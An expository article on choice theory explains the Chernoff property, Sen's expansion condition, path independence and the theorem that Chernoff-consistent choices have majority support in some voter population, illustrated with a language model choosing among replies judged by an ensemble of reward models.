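# The Chernoff property as a test of whether an AI model's choices have majority support in an ensemble of reward models

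## Menus, choices and the Chernoff property

The Chernoff property is a consistency condition in the theory of choice. It requires that a person who picks an option from a set also pick it from every subset that still contains it. Economists usually apply the condition to shoppers and voters, but it also bears on whether a majority of some collection of reward models could have endorsed every reply an AI system picks. Reward models score replies, and developers use the scores in training. Outsiders can often see which reply a system picks when different replies are available, but they usually cannot see the reward models or any other values behind the picks.

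*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by pluralist ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2023) proves that choices have the Chernoff property exactly when some population of voters endorses the chosen options by majority. The theorem assumes that a voter may be any relation between options and that some sets may yield no choice. Reward models are a more restricted kind of voter, so the theorem alone does not establish whether a model's choices have majority support in an ensemble of reward models.

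### The basic terms

Suppose a user asks a language model about a persistent cough. The model could give a short answer, a full answer that covers the possible causes, or a referral to a doctor. We call these replies short, full and referral.

A *menu* is a set of options offered together. Three replies make seven non-empty menus: the whole set, three pairs and three single replies. Menus shrink for ordinary reasons, such as a length limit that rules out the full answer or an operator who forbids medical referrals.

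A *choice rule* c assigns to each menu A the set c(A) of options chosen from it. If c(A) contains more than one option, any of them would do. It can also be empty, as in Alcantud and colleagues' example of a moderate voter who stays at home because both candidates are extreme. A choice rule is *decisive* if it chooses at least one option from every non-empty menu, and most of the older theory assumes that choice rules are decisive.

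A *ranking* is a complete and transitive ordering of the options, with ties allowed. Complete means that it compares any two options, and transitive means that if it puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it puts x at least as high as z. A *reward model* gives each option a numerical score, and the scores determine a ranking. Scores of 2.1 for short, 1.4 for full and 0.3 for referral put the replies in that order, and so do scores of 21, 14 and 3. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) notes that any increasing transformation of the scores represents the same preferences. A ranking *endorses* an option on a menu if it puts no other option on the menu higher. An *ensemble* is a finite collection of reward models or rankings, possibly with repeats.

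Here is an ensemble of three:

- the first reward model ranks full above short above referral;
- the second ranks short above full above referral;
- the third ranks short above referral above full.

Two of the three reward models endorse short on the whole menu. Two also endorse short over full, and all three endorse it over the referral. When the menu has only full and the referral, the first two models endorse full. Choosing by majority endorsement therefore gives a decisive rule, which picks short whenever it is on the menu and otherwise picks full over the referral. An outside observer sees only this rule and must work out whether any ensemble could have produced it.

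### The property, and how to break it

A choice rule has the *Chernoff property* when, having chosen an option from a menu, it also chooses that option from every smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, for all menus A and B and every option x:

if x ∈ A ⊆ B and x ∈ c(B), then x ∈ c(A).

Read backwards, the condition forbids comebacks. An option that the rule rejects from a small menu stays rejected however many options join the menu.

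In the best-known violation of the Chernoff property, a diner offered apple or blueberry pie chooses apple, then switches to blueberry on learning that there is also cherry. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) retell this story, traditionally credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*. In symbols, c({apple, blueberry}) = {apple}, but c({apple, blueberry, cherry}) = {blueberry}. This violates the property because the diner chooses blueberry from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, although it is on both. Switching to cherry would not have violated the property, because cherry is not on the smaller menu.

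A language model would commit the same violation if it sent the short answer when only short and full were available, but sent the full answer when a referral was also possible. Majority endorsement by reward models could not produce this pattern, because any reward model that ranks nothing above full on the larger menu also ranks nothing above it on the smaller one. The majority rule of the three reward models above satisfies the Chernoff property. It chooses only short from the whole menu, and it chooses short again from both pairs that contain it. The property does not restrict its choice of full over referral, because it chose neither from the whole menu.

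The Chernoff property requires chosen options to stay chosen on any smaller menu that still contains them, but it doesn't restrict what happens to unchosen options. Suppose a model chooses only the short answer when the full answer, the short answer and the referral are all available, but would accept either the short answer or the referral when a length limit removes the full answer. This satisfies the property because the short answer is still chosen, even though the referral was not chosen before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy glosses the property as meaning that removing unchosen alternatives does not influence choice, which is a little too strong. A separate condition is needed to prevent previously unchosen options from being added. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) traces one such condition to postulate 5* in the same paper by Chernoff.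 It requires the set of chosen options to stay exactly the same when a smaller menu still contains everything chosen from the larger one.

That paper is "Rational Selection of Decision Functions", which the statistician Herman Chernoff published in 1954. The economist Amartya Sen renamed the condition "property α" in 1971, and economists mostly use Sen's label or call it contraction consistency. Benavoli and Azzimonti, writing for machine-learning researchers, keep Chernoff's name. Alcantud and colleagues quote the economist Klaus Nehring, who called the condition "the mother of all choice consistency conditions". However, Sen argued in 1993 that sensible people sometimes have good reason to violate it.

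### The expansion condition and Sen's theorem

The Chernoff property governs the move from a large menu to a small one. Sen's *expansion condition*, also called property γ, governs the move in the other direction: if a rule chooses x from menu A and also from menu B, it chooses x from the combined menu A ∪ B. Brandt and Harrenstein show that the two conditions are the halves of a single equivalence. For every option x that is on both A and B,

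x ∈ c(A ∪ B) if and only if x ∈ c(A) and x ∈ c(B).

From left to right this is the Chernoff property, and from right to left it is the expansion condition.

Sen showed in 1971 that a decisive choice rule satisfies both properties exactly when there is a single relation, "x beats y", such that the rule always chooses the options that nothing else on the menu beats. Theorists say that such a rule maximises the relation, or that the relation rationalises the rule.

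One direction is easy to prove. If a rule chooses the unbeaten options, then an unbeaten option x stays unbeaten when other options are removed from the menu, so the Chernoff property holds. If nothing in A beats x and nothing in B beats x, then nothing in A ∪ B beats x, so expansion holds.

For the other direction, let x beat y when c({x, y}) = {x}. Suppose the rule chooses x from a menu A. By the Chernoff property, it also chooses x from {x, y} for every other y in A, so no y in A beats x. Conversely, suppose nothing in A beats x. Then for every other y in A, c({x, y}) is not {y}, and it is not empty because the rule is decisive, so it contains x. The union of these pairs is A, so applying the expansion condition repeatedly gives x ∈ c(A). The rule therefore chooses exactly the unbeaten options.

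That last step relies on decisiveness. Alcantud and colleagues report that Aizerman and Aleskerov extended the theorem to rules that sometimes choose nothing. In the extended version, the relation may let two options beat each other or an option beat itself.

Sen's relation need not be a ranking, even for decisive rules. The earlier model sends only the short answer when all three replies are available, and allows either the short answer or the referral when the full answer is unavailable. Suppose it also chooses only short from short and full, and only full from full and referral. Then short beats full, full beats referral, and neither short nor referral beats the other. Both of Sen's conditions hold, but no ranking fits, because a ranking with short above full and full above referral must also put short above referral.

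Choices that follow a ranking must meet a stronger condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a smaller menu still contains some of the options chosen from a larger one, the rule must choose exactly those options from the smaller menu. As Brandt and Harrenstein recount, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that a rule satisfies this axiom if and only if its choices come from a complete and transitive relation. Any ranking of finitely many options can be written as scores, so a decisive rule satisfies the axiom exactly when one reward model could account for its choices. The model just described fails the axiom on the menu of short and referral, where the axiom permits only short.

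The Chernoff property can also hold without the expansion condition. Take two reward models with opposite tastes. One ranks short above full above referral, and the other ranks referral above full above short. Let the rule choose every reply that at least one of them puts first among those available:

| Menu | Chosen |
|---|---|
| short, full, referral | short, referral |
| short, full | short, full |
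| full, referral | full, referral |
| short, referral | short, referral |

The rule chooses short and referral from the whole menu and from every pair they belong to, so the Chernoff property holds. Expansion fails because the rule chooses the full answer, which both reward models rank second, from {short, full} and from {full, referral} but not from the union of the two. By Sen's theorem, no single relation can produce these choices. Neither reply in any pair beats the other, so choices based on a single relation would have to include all three replies on the whole menu. Benavoli and Azzimonti call rules of this kind pseudo-rational. Requiring both of Sen's conditions would exclude such a rule, even though two coherent reward models generate it. Of the two conditions, only the Chernoff property matters for endorsement by a majority of voters.

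### Arrow's independence condition is something else

Part of the literature calls the Chernoff property "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is confusing because several other conditions share that name. A closely related one comes from John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining. It requires that if the outcome agreed on from a large set of possibilities also lies in a subset, it should be the outcome there too. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, study this condition for rules that choose exactly one option from each set, where it is equivalent to the Chernoff property. Another condition with the same name, introduced by Duncan Luce in 1959, concerns the probabilities of choices.

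Arrow's condition, the most famous of them, comes from voting theory and applies to procedures that turn a *profile*, a list of the voters' rankings, into a social comparison of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* outlines the condition as requiring that the social comparison of any two options depend only on how the voters compare those two. So if every voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the procedure must also compare x and y the same way in both. The Chernoff property concerns choices from different menus under one ensemble, while Arrow's condition concerns results across different ensembles. An observer who sees only one AI system's choices, made under one unknown ensemble, can therefore look for violations of the Chernoff property. Testing Arrow's condition would require choices made under at least two ensembles, together with the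 rankings in each.

Either condition can hold without the other, as the Borda count shows. This scoring method gives each reply two points for every first place, one for every second place and none for a last place. Suppose three of five reward models rank short above full above referral, and the other two rank full above referral above short. Full gets 7 points, short 6 and referral 2, so full wins. Holliday and Pacuit distinguish two ways to proceed if the referral is then withdrawn.

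The first way keeps the old totals, so full still beats short by 7 to 6. The Chernoff property cannot fail here, because the same fixed scores determine the choice from every menu. Arrow's condition fails, however. If the two dissenting reward models move the referral from second place to last, the totals become 8 for short and 7 for full, so short now wins even though no reward model changed how it ranks those two replies against each other.

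The second way is to score the remaining replies again. Three of the five reward models put short above full, so short now wins. Full won on the larger menu but loses on the smaller one, which violates the Chernoff property. Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* writes an independence requirement of Arrow's type as C(S; R) = C(S; R|S), where R is the profile and R|S is the profile with everything outside the menu S deleted. Rescoring still meets this requirement, because it uses no rankings of replies outside the menu.

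Several critics have accused Arrow of confusing the two ideas. In arguing for his independence condition, Arrow imagined a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their rankings, which is a case of a shrinking menu. Holliday and Pacuit agree with the critics that this example does not support Arrow's condition. They think it does not support a Chernoff-style condition on elections either, and shows at most that the dead candidate's name should be struck from the ballots before counting. Arrow also gave a numerical example. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y, with four points for a first place down to one for a last. Candidate x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y is removed and the votes are recounted with three points for a first place, x and z tie on 7. Arrow took this as a failure of independence. Removing y does not violate the Chernoff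 property, because x is still among the winners, but it does violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because z is now a winner too.

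## Explaining choices by several rankings instead of one

If a rule chooses exactly one option from every menu, the Chernoff property guarantees that it follows a single strict ranking. Suppose the rule chooses x over y and y over z. It cannot choose y from {x, y, z}, because the Chernoff property would then require it to choose y from {x, y}. It cannot choose z either, because it would then have to choose z from {y, z}. So it chooses x, and by the Chernoff property it also chooses x from {x, z}. The choices from pairs therefore form a strict ranking. The option chosen from a larger menu is also chosen when paired with any other option on that menu, so it ranks highest there. A single-option rule that violates the Chernoff property needs another explanation, and one candidate is that its choices result from several rankings.

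### A separate ranking for each menu

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) worked out this idea for rules that choose exactly one option from every menu. By their definition, a collection of strict rankings explains such a rule if, for every menu, at least one of the rankings puts the chosen option first among those available. The definition does not specify which ranking should apply to which menu.

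One of their examples is a diner from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers steak and chicken, but orders steak when it offers steak, chicken and frog's legs. This violates the Chernoff property, and no single ranking can put steak both above and below chicken. Two rankings can explain it:

- when there are no frog's legs, chicken above steak;
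- when there are frog's legs, steak above chicken above frog's legs.

*The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2010) gives the usual reason why a diner switches to steak tartare when frog's legs are also on the menu. Frog's legs are hard to prepare, so a restaurant that offers them probably has a skilled chef, and a good steak tartare takes skill. Two rankings also explain the choices of the language model that switches from the short answer to the full one when a referral becomes possible.

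The same method can explain any single-option rule. If each menu has its own ranking, with the rule's choice from that menu at the top, the definition is satisfied. With N options, N rankings are enough to explain every such rule, provided each has a different option at the top. Because an explanation always exists, an observer learns nothing from finding one. Kalai and colleagues therefore look at the smallest number of rankings that will do, and regard an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

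### Counting the rankings

N − 1 rankings are always enough. We can build them from any option b that the rule does not choose from the full set. For each of the other N − 1 options, we use a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the rule chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ranking with a first explains the choice. If it chooses b, the menu is not the full set, so some option x is missing from it. The ranking with x first has b second, so b is the highest option on that menu.

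Kalai and colleagues proved that the share of rules needing fewer than N − 1 rankings tends to zero as the number of options, N, grows. If two rankings share a top option, it can be moved to the bottom of one of them and the rankings will still explain every choice, so we can assume that each ranking has a different top option. If N − 2 rankings are enough, at least two options, a and b, are therefore not at the top of any ranking. We can label them so that at most half of the rankings put a above b, and call the set of top options in those rankings T. The rule then never chooses a from a menu containing a, b and all of T, because any ranking with a above b puts its own top option higher still, and every other ranking puts b above a. There are at least 2^((N−2)/2) such menus, and a random rule is very unlikely to avoid a in every one of them. For 20 options, the resulting bound shows that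 fewer than 0.2% of rules need fewer than 19 rankings.

Rules that people might follow often need fewer rankings. Suppose someone picks the most moral option unless it requires too great a sacrifice, in which case they pick the most selfish one. Two rankings explain these choices. If the person instead switches to self-interest only when even the most moral option falls below some moral standard, one ranking is enough. It lists the options that meet the standard first, in order of morality, and then the rest in order of self-interest. If a recruiting officer hires the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants, explaining the choices takes as many rankings as there are fields.

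Always choosing the second-best option takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up. Kalai and colleagues mention Daniel McFadden's observation that people in restaurants tend to order the second-cheapest wine. Number four wines from the cheapest, and take these two rankings:

- 2, 1, 4, 3;
- 3, 4, 1, 2.

If wines 1 and 2 are both on the list, the first ranking gives wine 2. If only one of them is, the second ranking gives the cheapest other wine on the list. If neither is, the list consists of wines 3 and 4, and the first ranking gives wine 4. Doubling the number of wines adds one ranking, so a list of 1,000 wines takes ten rankings.

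To show that fewer rankings are not enough, let z be the most expensive wine. Without loss of generality, assume each ranking orders the wines above z from cheapest to most expensive. Suppose wines x and y are above z in exactly the same rankings, and x is cheaper than y. Then no ranking puts y first among x, y and z, although the customer chooses y, the second-cheapest of the three. So each wine other than z must be above z in a different set of rankings. That set can't include every ranking, because the customer chooses z when the list has only z and one other wine. With n rankings there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so N − 1 is at most 2ⁿ − 1.

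Ten rankings are a strange way to explain the choices of a customer who simply thinks the cheapest wine is undrinkable, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right axis requires more than N − 6√N rankings, although the voter's rule takes one sentence to describe. The number of rankings is therefore a poor guide to how complicated the underlying procedure is.

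The smallest number of rankings can also be hard to find. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, showed that deciding whether K rankings suffice is NP-complete when the observed choices come from an arbitrary list of menus. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long. Their proof starts from a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. Each point gets a menu made up of itself and all the points it has no line to, and it is the choice from that menu. Two points without a line between them are on each other's menus, so one ranking cannot explain both choices. Explaining the choices with K rankings therefore means splitting the graph into K groups in which every point has a line to every other point in its group, which is a known NP-complete problem.

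Demuynck showed that the problem stays NP-complete for any fixed K of two or more, though testing for a single ranking is easy. Apesteguia and Ballester also found that the search is less hard, relative to the amount of data, when an observer has seen a single-option rule's choice from every menu. But even 15 options make more than 32,000 menus to observe.

### The same rankings for every menu

A stricter approach is to apply the same full collection of rankings to every menu. Each option the rule chooses must still come first in at least one ranking, but, as Kopylov (2019) explains in *Minimal Rationalizations*, the rule must also choose every option that comes first in any of them. It may therefore choose several options from one menu.

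Aizerman and Malishevski, two Soviet control theorists, proved in 1981 that a decisive rule has an explanation of this kind exactly when it is *path independent*, a condition due to the economist Charles Plott. In symbols, for all menus A and B,

c(A ∪ B) = c(c(A) ∪ c(B)).

That is, choosing from menus A and B separately and then choosing again among the winners gives the same result as choosing from both menus combined. The menus may overlap.

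For decisive rules, path independence amounts to the Chernoff property plus the requirement that removing unchosen options adds nothing to the choice:

if c(B) ⊆ A ⊆ B, then c(A) ⊆ c(B).

This second condition is Aizerman's axiom. The Chernoff property gives the opposite inclusion, so the two conditions together make c(A) and c(B) equal, as Chernoff's postulate 5* requires.

*Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan, 2021) gives a short proof that path independence is equivalent to the Chernoff property combined with the condition that removing unchosen options leaves the choice unchanged. If both conditions hold, the Chernoff property implies that anything chosen from A ∪ B is also chosen from whichever of A and B contains it. So c(A) ∪ c(B) includes everything chosen from A ∪ B, and removing the other options leaves the choice unchanged. Conversely, if path independence holds, everything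 chosen from A ∪ B lies in c(A) or c(B). This gives the Chernoff property when B contains only the options removed from the larger set to leave A. For the second condition, suppose A is a subset of B and contains c(B). Path independence gives c(B) = c(c(A) ∪ c(B)), because A ∪ B = B. It also gives c(A) = c(c(A) ∪ c(B)), because A = A ∪ c(B) and choosing again from c(B) changes nothing. So c(A) = c(B).

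The model in the previous section that sometimes accepts a referral shows what the extra condition excludes:

| Menu | Chosen |
|---|---|
| short, full, referral | short |
| short, full | short |
| full, referral | full |
| short, referral | short, referral |

These choices have the Chernoff property, but removing the unchosen full answer makes the referral acceptable, so path independence fails. The model chooses both short and referral from {short, referral}, and only short from {short, full}. In a final round between the winners, short and referral, it accepts both, although it chooses only short from all three at once. No fixed collection of rankings could produce these choices. Since the model chooses only short from the whole menu, every ranking would have to put short strictly above the other two, so none could support choosing the referral when short is available.

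A fixed collection of rankings always gives a path-independent rule. An option at the top of a ranking stays there when other options are removed, so the Chernoff property holds. If a smaller menu still contains everything chosen from the larger one, it contains each ranking's top options, so no ranking has a new top option.

For the other direction, Alva and Doğan build the rankings from the choices. They start with the full set and list any option that the rule chooses from it, then any option it chooses from what remains, and so on until nothing is left. There is always an option to list because the rule is decisive. The collection consists of all the rankings that can be built this way.

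If x is the highest option on menu A in one of these rankings, then all of A remained when x was listed. The rule chose x from the remaining options, so by the Chernoff property it also chooses x from A. Conversely, if the rule chooses x from A, we can build a ranking that puts x above everything else in A. At each step, we list an option outside A that the rule chooses from the remaining options, until there are no such options. Everything the rule then chooses from the remaining options lies in A, so by the extra condition it makes the same choice from A as from the remaining options. That choice includes x, so we can list x next.

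Choices can be explained by several rankings only if the rule is decisive, meaning that it always chooses something, because a ranking has a top option on every menu. Path independence does not guarantee this. *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* describes a path-independent rule that chooses whichever options on the menu belong to some fixed set, so it chooses nothing when the menu has no options from that set.

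The construction can produce far more rankings than necessary. For one of the rules in the previous section, it gives four rankings, although two reward models with opposite rankings generated the rule. Kopylov shows that for a rule generated by two opposite rankings of N options, the construction gives 2^(N−1) rankings. His algorithm finds a smallest collection of rankings for any path-independent rule that needs at most k. For fixed k, the number of steps grows polynomially with N, and the algorithm uses only choices from menus of up to k + 1 options.

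Some simple rules take a huge number of rankings to explain. A rule that ranks options by a single score and always keeps the best two will choose the lowest-scoring option from a menu of two, but never from a menu of three. Each ranking can therefore put that option above at most one other, so with N options it takes N − 1 rankings to put it above each of the others once. Kopylov calculates that keeping the best ten of 20 options takes 92,378 rankings. A single reward model could produce that shortlist, so the size of the smallest ensemble does not measure how many reward models were involved.

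### Weaker relations in place of rankings

In *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, Stewart (2020) allows the fixed collection to contain any acyclic relations, not just rankings. A relation is acyclic if no chain of options, each beating the next, leads back to its start. It need not be transitive and may leave some pairs uncompared. The rule must choose exactly the options that are unbeaten on the menu according to at least one relation.

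This admits more rules. Suppose a model chooses only short from the whole menu but accepts either reply from every pair. Rankings can't explain this, because removing the full answer adds the referral to the choice. Two acyclic relations can:

- short beats referral and referral beats full, with no verdict between short and full;
- short beats full and full beats referral, with no verdict between short and referral.

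Both leave only short unbeaten on the whole menu, and between them they leave each reply unbeaten in every pair it belongs to.

Stewart proves that decisive rules have an explanation of this kind exactly when they satisfy the Chernoff property and a weakened form of the expansion condition. Under the weakened condition, if the rule chooses x alone from A, and chooses x from B, perhaps along with other options, it must choose x from A ∪ B. This is necessary because an acyclic relation leaves at least one option unbeaten on every menu. If the rule chooses x alone from A, every relation must therefore leave x unbeaten on A. Since the rule also chooses x from B, at least one of these relations leaves x unbeaten on B, and therefore on A ∪ B.

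The Chernoff property alone is still not enough. Suppose the model in the last example instead chooses only full from full and referral. The Chernoff property still holds, because the model chooses only short from the whole menu, and short is still among its choices from both pairs that contain it. But full must now beat referral in every relation in the collection, and in at least one of them short must not beat full. In that relation, nothing on the whole menu beats full, so the model should have chosen full from the whole menu. Covering every rule that has the Chernoff property requires relations that can reject everything on a menu, as some of the voters in Alcantud and colleagues' theorem do.

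### What a fixed collection can rule out

Explaining each menu separately allows the same rankings to support opposite behaviour. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, an earlier version of their 2023 paper, give an example that can be applied to the three replies. One ranking puts short above full above referral, and the other puts referral above short above full. These two rankings explain both a model that chooses short from the whole menu but the referral when only those two are available, and a model that does the reverse. Both models choose short over full and the referral over full, and one of the two rankings places each of their other choices first among the available replies.

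If both rankings apply to every menu, they allow only one rule, which accepts short and referral whenever both are available. Alcantud and colleagues compare this to a mother who rents a film for her two children and flips a coin between their favourites. The children's rankings alone determine which films are eligible.

No fixed collection of rankings can explain the diner's choices. He orders only chicken when the alternative is steak, so every ranking would have to put chicken above steak, and none could then put steak first when frog's legs are added. If a rule always chooses a single option, every ranking in a fixed collection must put that option first, so any one of the rankings would explain the rule by itself. There are 24 rules for choosing one reply from each menu of short, full and referral. Picking a ranking for each menu can explain all 24, using at most two different rankings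 per rule, but fixed collections can explain only six. With four replies, fixed collections can explain only 24 of the 20,736 rules.

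## The theorem linking the Chernoff property to majority endorsement

Rankings can explain only some of the rules that have the Chernoff property, and acyclic relations can explain more but not all. Alcantud and colleagues cover the rest by allowing a voter to be any relation. They also let the number of supporters an option needs vary, from a single voter to a majority or even 99% of voters.

### Voters, supporters and shares

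A voter, in this theorem, is a relation that specifies which options rule out which. On a menu A, the voter endorses every option that nothing in A rules out:

v(A) = {x ∈ A : no y in A rules out x}.

The relation does not have to meet any conditions. It may contain cycles and, unlike a ranking, it may let an option rule itself out or let two options rule each other out. The voter never endorses an option that rules itself out. Alcantud and colleagues give the example of a diner with a chocolate allergy in a restaurant whose only dessert is chocolate cake. If two options rule each other out, the voter endorses neither when both are on the menu, even if it endorses either one alone. An example is the moderate who stays at home when both candidates are extreme.

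Economists usually require that if x rules out y, then y does not rule out x. A voter that meets this requirement can reject everything only on menus of three or more options. Alcantud and colleagues drop the requirement because they see nothing irrational in refusing the only dessert on offer or both of two candidates.

The proofs rely heavily on two extreme voters. A *neutral voter* endorses every option on every menu, because no option rules out itself or any other. The second voter rejects everything, because every option rules itself out.

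A *population* is a finite list of voters, possibly with repeats. Its members can stand for people, for one person's conflicting motives or for separate criteria. A *share* s is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A population of k voters endorses a choice rule c at share s when, for every menu A and every option x in A,

x ∈ c(A) if and only if more than s·k of the voters endorse x on A.

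At share 0, an option needs only one supporter to be among those chosen. Share ½ is majority endorsement. Alcantud and colleagues call the first case liberal and the second democratic.

Their theorem states that the following are equivalent for any choice rule c, decisive or not:

- c has the Chernoff property;
- at some share, there is a population that endorses c;
- at every share, there is a population that endorses c.

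Aizerman and Aleskerov had already proved the equivalence for share 0 in a 1995 book. The 2023 paper extends it to all the others.

The theorem would fail if an option needed every voter's support. The rule would then choose an option exactly when no voter's relation rules it out, so we could merge all the relations into one and get the same choices from a single voter. A single voter's choices always satisfy Sen's expansion condition, which many rules with the Chernoff property violate. Requiring a share of 0.99 is less demanding than requiring unanimity because the population can be arbitrarily large. In a population of 1,000, an option can meet the 0.99 threshold with nine voters against it.

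### Shrinking a menu never loses a supporter

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose a population endorses c at share s, and c chooses x from a menu B. Let A be a smaller menu that still contains x. As in Sen's theorem, removing options cannot make a voter stop supporting x, so x has at least as many supporters on A as on B. The threshold is still s·k, so c chooses x from A.

This argument does not depend on the share or on what the voters are like, so a single violation shows that no population could produce the rule at any share. Alcantud and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for three options that accepts every option on every menu except {x, z}, from which it chooses only x. The rule accepts z from the full set, so enough voters must support z there. They all still support z when y is removed, but the rule rejects z from {x, z}.

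### Building voters from the largest menus

To prove the other direction, we take a rule with the Chernoff property and construct a population that endorses it. We first consider the case where the share is 0.

For each option x that the rule ever chooses, we list the largest menus from which it chooses x, meaning those where the rule would stop choosing x if we added anything else. The rule chooses x from a menu B containing x exactly when B is a subset of a listed menu. If B is a subset of a listed menu, the Chernoff property guarantees that the rule chooses x from B. Conversely, if the rule chooses x from B, we can keep adding options to B until any further addition would make the rule stop choosing x, and the resulting menu is on the list.

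Let k be the length of the longest list. We extend each shorter list to length k by repeating its last menu, and write M(x, j) for the menu in position j on the list for x. We define k voters. For voter j, every option outside M(x, j) rules out x. If the rule never chooses x from any menu, then x rules itself out for every voter.

Voter j then endorses x on a menu B exactly when B contains nothing from outside M(x, j), which means that B fits inside M(x, j). So at least one voter endorses x on B exactly when B fits inside a menu on the list for x, and that is when the rule chooses x. (If the rule never chooses anything, one voter that rejects everything is enough.)

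The proof constructs these voters only to show that a suitable population exists. The order of each list is arbitrary, so voter j's attitude to one option need not be related to its attitude to another. The proof gives no reason to think that these voters resemble whatever produced the choices.

To get from a single supporter to a majority, we add k neutral voters, who vote for every option on a menu, to the k original voters. An option that the rule chooses also gets at least one vote from the original voters, so more than half of the 2k voters support it. An option that the rule does not choose gets votes only from the neutral voters, who are exactly half the total and so not a majority. The argument also works with k − 1 neutral voters. There are then 2k − 1 voters in all, and chosen options get at least k votes, which is more than half, while the others get k − 1, which is less than half.

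### An example with three replies

Alcantud and colleagues give a small example, which we can restate using the replies to the question about a cough. Suppose a model accepts either the short or the full answer when only those two are available. It chooses the short answer over the referral, the full answer over the referral, and only the short answer when all three are available. It accepts any reply that is available alone.

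These choices have the Chernoff property but violate the expansion condition, because the model chooses full from both pairs that contain it but not from the whole menu.

The largest menu from which the model chooses short is the whole menu. It chooses full from {short, full} and {full, referral}, but from no larger menu, and it chooses referral only when that is the only option. The longest list therefore has two menus, so the construction gives two voters. The first ranks short above full above referral, so short rules out full, and both rule out referral. For the second, short and full rule out referral, and referral rules out full. We can call this the torn voter, because full and referral rule each other out. It might represent the view that a full answer is reckless when a referral is possible, and that a referral is unhelpful when a full answer is possible.

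The last column of the table counts the votes after we add one neutral voter, which makes two votes a majority.

| Menu | Chosen | Ranking endorses | Torn voter endorses | Votes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, full, referral | short | short | short | short 3, full 1, referral 1 |
| short, full | short, full | short | short, full | short 3, full 2 |
| full, referral | full | full | nothing | full 2, referral 1 |
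| short, referral | short | short | short | short 3, referral 1 |

Neither population could be smaller. One voter cannot produce these choices at any share, because the choices violate the expansion condition. Two voters can produce them at share 0 but not by majority, because a majority of two is both voters, and two voters who must agree are equivalent to one voter with a merged relation.

At share 0, every population that endorses this rule must include a voter like the torn one. Some voter must endorse full when the only alternative is short. That voter must not endorse full on the whole menu, so for that voter the referral must beat full. But the voter can't endorse the referral on the menu of full and referral either, because the model never chooses the referral from that pair. The voter therefore endorses nothing on that menu. The acyclic relations that Stewart allows always leave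 something unbeaten, so they cannot explain the rule.

### Reaching other shares

The population of three endorses the same rule at any share from one third up to but not including two thirds, not just at ½. This is because a chosen option always has at least two of the three votes and an unchosen one has at most one.

Adding neutral voters raises this range. In a population made up of the ranking, the torn voter and nine neutral voters, each chosen option has at least ten of the 11 votes and every other option has nine. If the required share is 0.9, an option needs more than 9.9 votes, so the population still endorses the rule.

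Adding voters that reject everything lowers the range, because the population grows but no option gains votes. If three such voters join the original three, chosen options have at least two votes out of six and the others have at most one, so the range runs from one sixth up to but not including one third.

Alcantud and colleagues prove the general case by combining the two. They start with n voters that endorse the rule at share 0, take m copies of each, and add m² neutral voters, who approve every option. Each chosen option then has at least m² + m votes from the m² + mn voters, and each unchosen option has exactly m². As m grows, both fractions approach 1, so for a large enough m the dividing line between them is above the intended share s. Adding voters who reject every option then lowers the line to s. Irrational shares take some extra work because the number of voters must be whole.

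Neutral voters alone are enough, which shortens the proof. Start with k voters that endorse the rule at share 0 and add a neutral ones. Unchosen options have exactly a votes and chosen ones have at least a + 1, so the bar s(k + a) must be at least a and less than a + 1. Equivalently, s(k + a) − a must be at least 0 and less than 1. This difference starts at sk when a is 0 and falls by 1 − s with each neutral voter, so its last value before it turns negative is less than 1 − s, and therefore less than 1. If we stop adding neutral voters there, the population endorses the rule at share s. The argument also works for irrational shares.

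### How many voters it takes

The theorem makes all shares equivalent, so Alcantud and colleagues look for differences in the smallest number of voters each share requires. They focus on share 0 and majority endorsement.

At share 0, the smallest number of voters is exactly k, the length of the longest list of largest menus. The construction shows that k voters are enough. Fewer are not enough, because no voter can endorse x on two different menus from the list for x. If one did, nothing in either menu would rule out x for that voter, so the voter would also endorse x on the two menus combined. The rule would then have to choose x from the combined menu, which is larger than at least one of the two. This contradicts the assumption that neither menu could be enlarged with x still chosen. Each menu on the list therefore needs its own voter.

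This also gives a limit on how many voters any rule can need. No menu on the list for x contains another. A theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 gives the largest possible number of subsets of a finite set when none contains another: it is the number of subsets of half the set's size, rounded down. The menus on the list for x differ only in which of the other n − 1 options they include, so k is at most

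C(n − 1, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, and the brackets mean rounding down. The limit is two voters for three options, ten for six and 126 for ten. It grows roughly like 2ⁿ/√n. Alcantud and colleagues prove that for every n there is a rule that reaches it.

Their six-option example is such a rule. With the options numbered 0 to 5, it accepts every option on a menu, except option 0 when the menu has four or more options. At share 0 this takes at least ten voters. Options 1 to 5 form ten pairs, and the rule accepts option 0 alongside each pair. A voter that endorsed option 0 alongside two different pairs would also endorse it on the combined menu, which has at least four options, so each pair needs a different voter.

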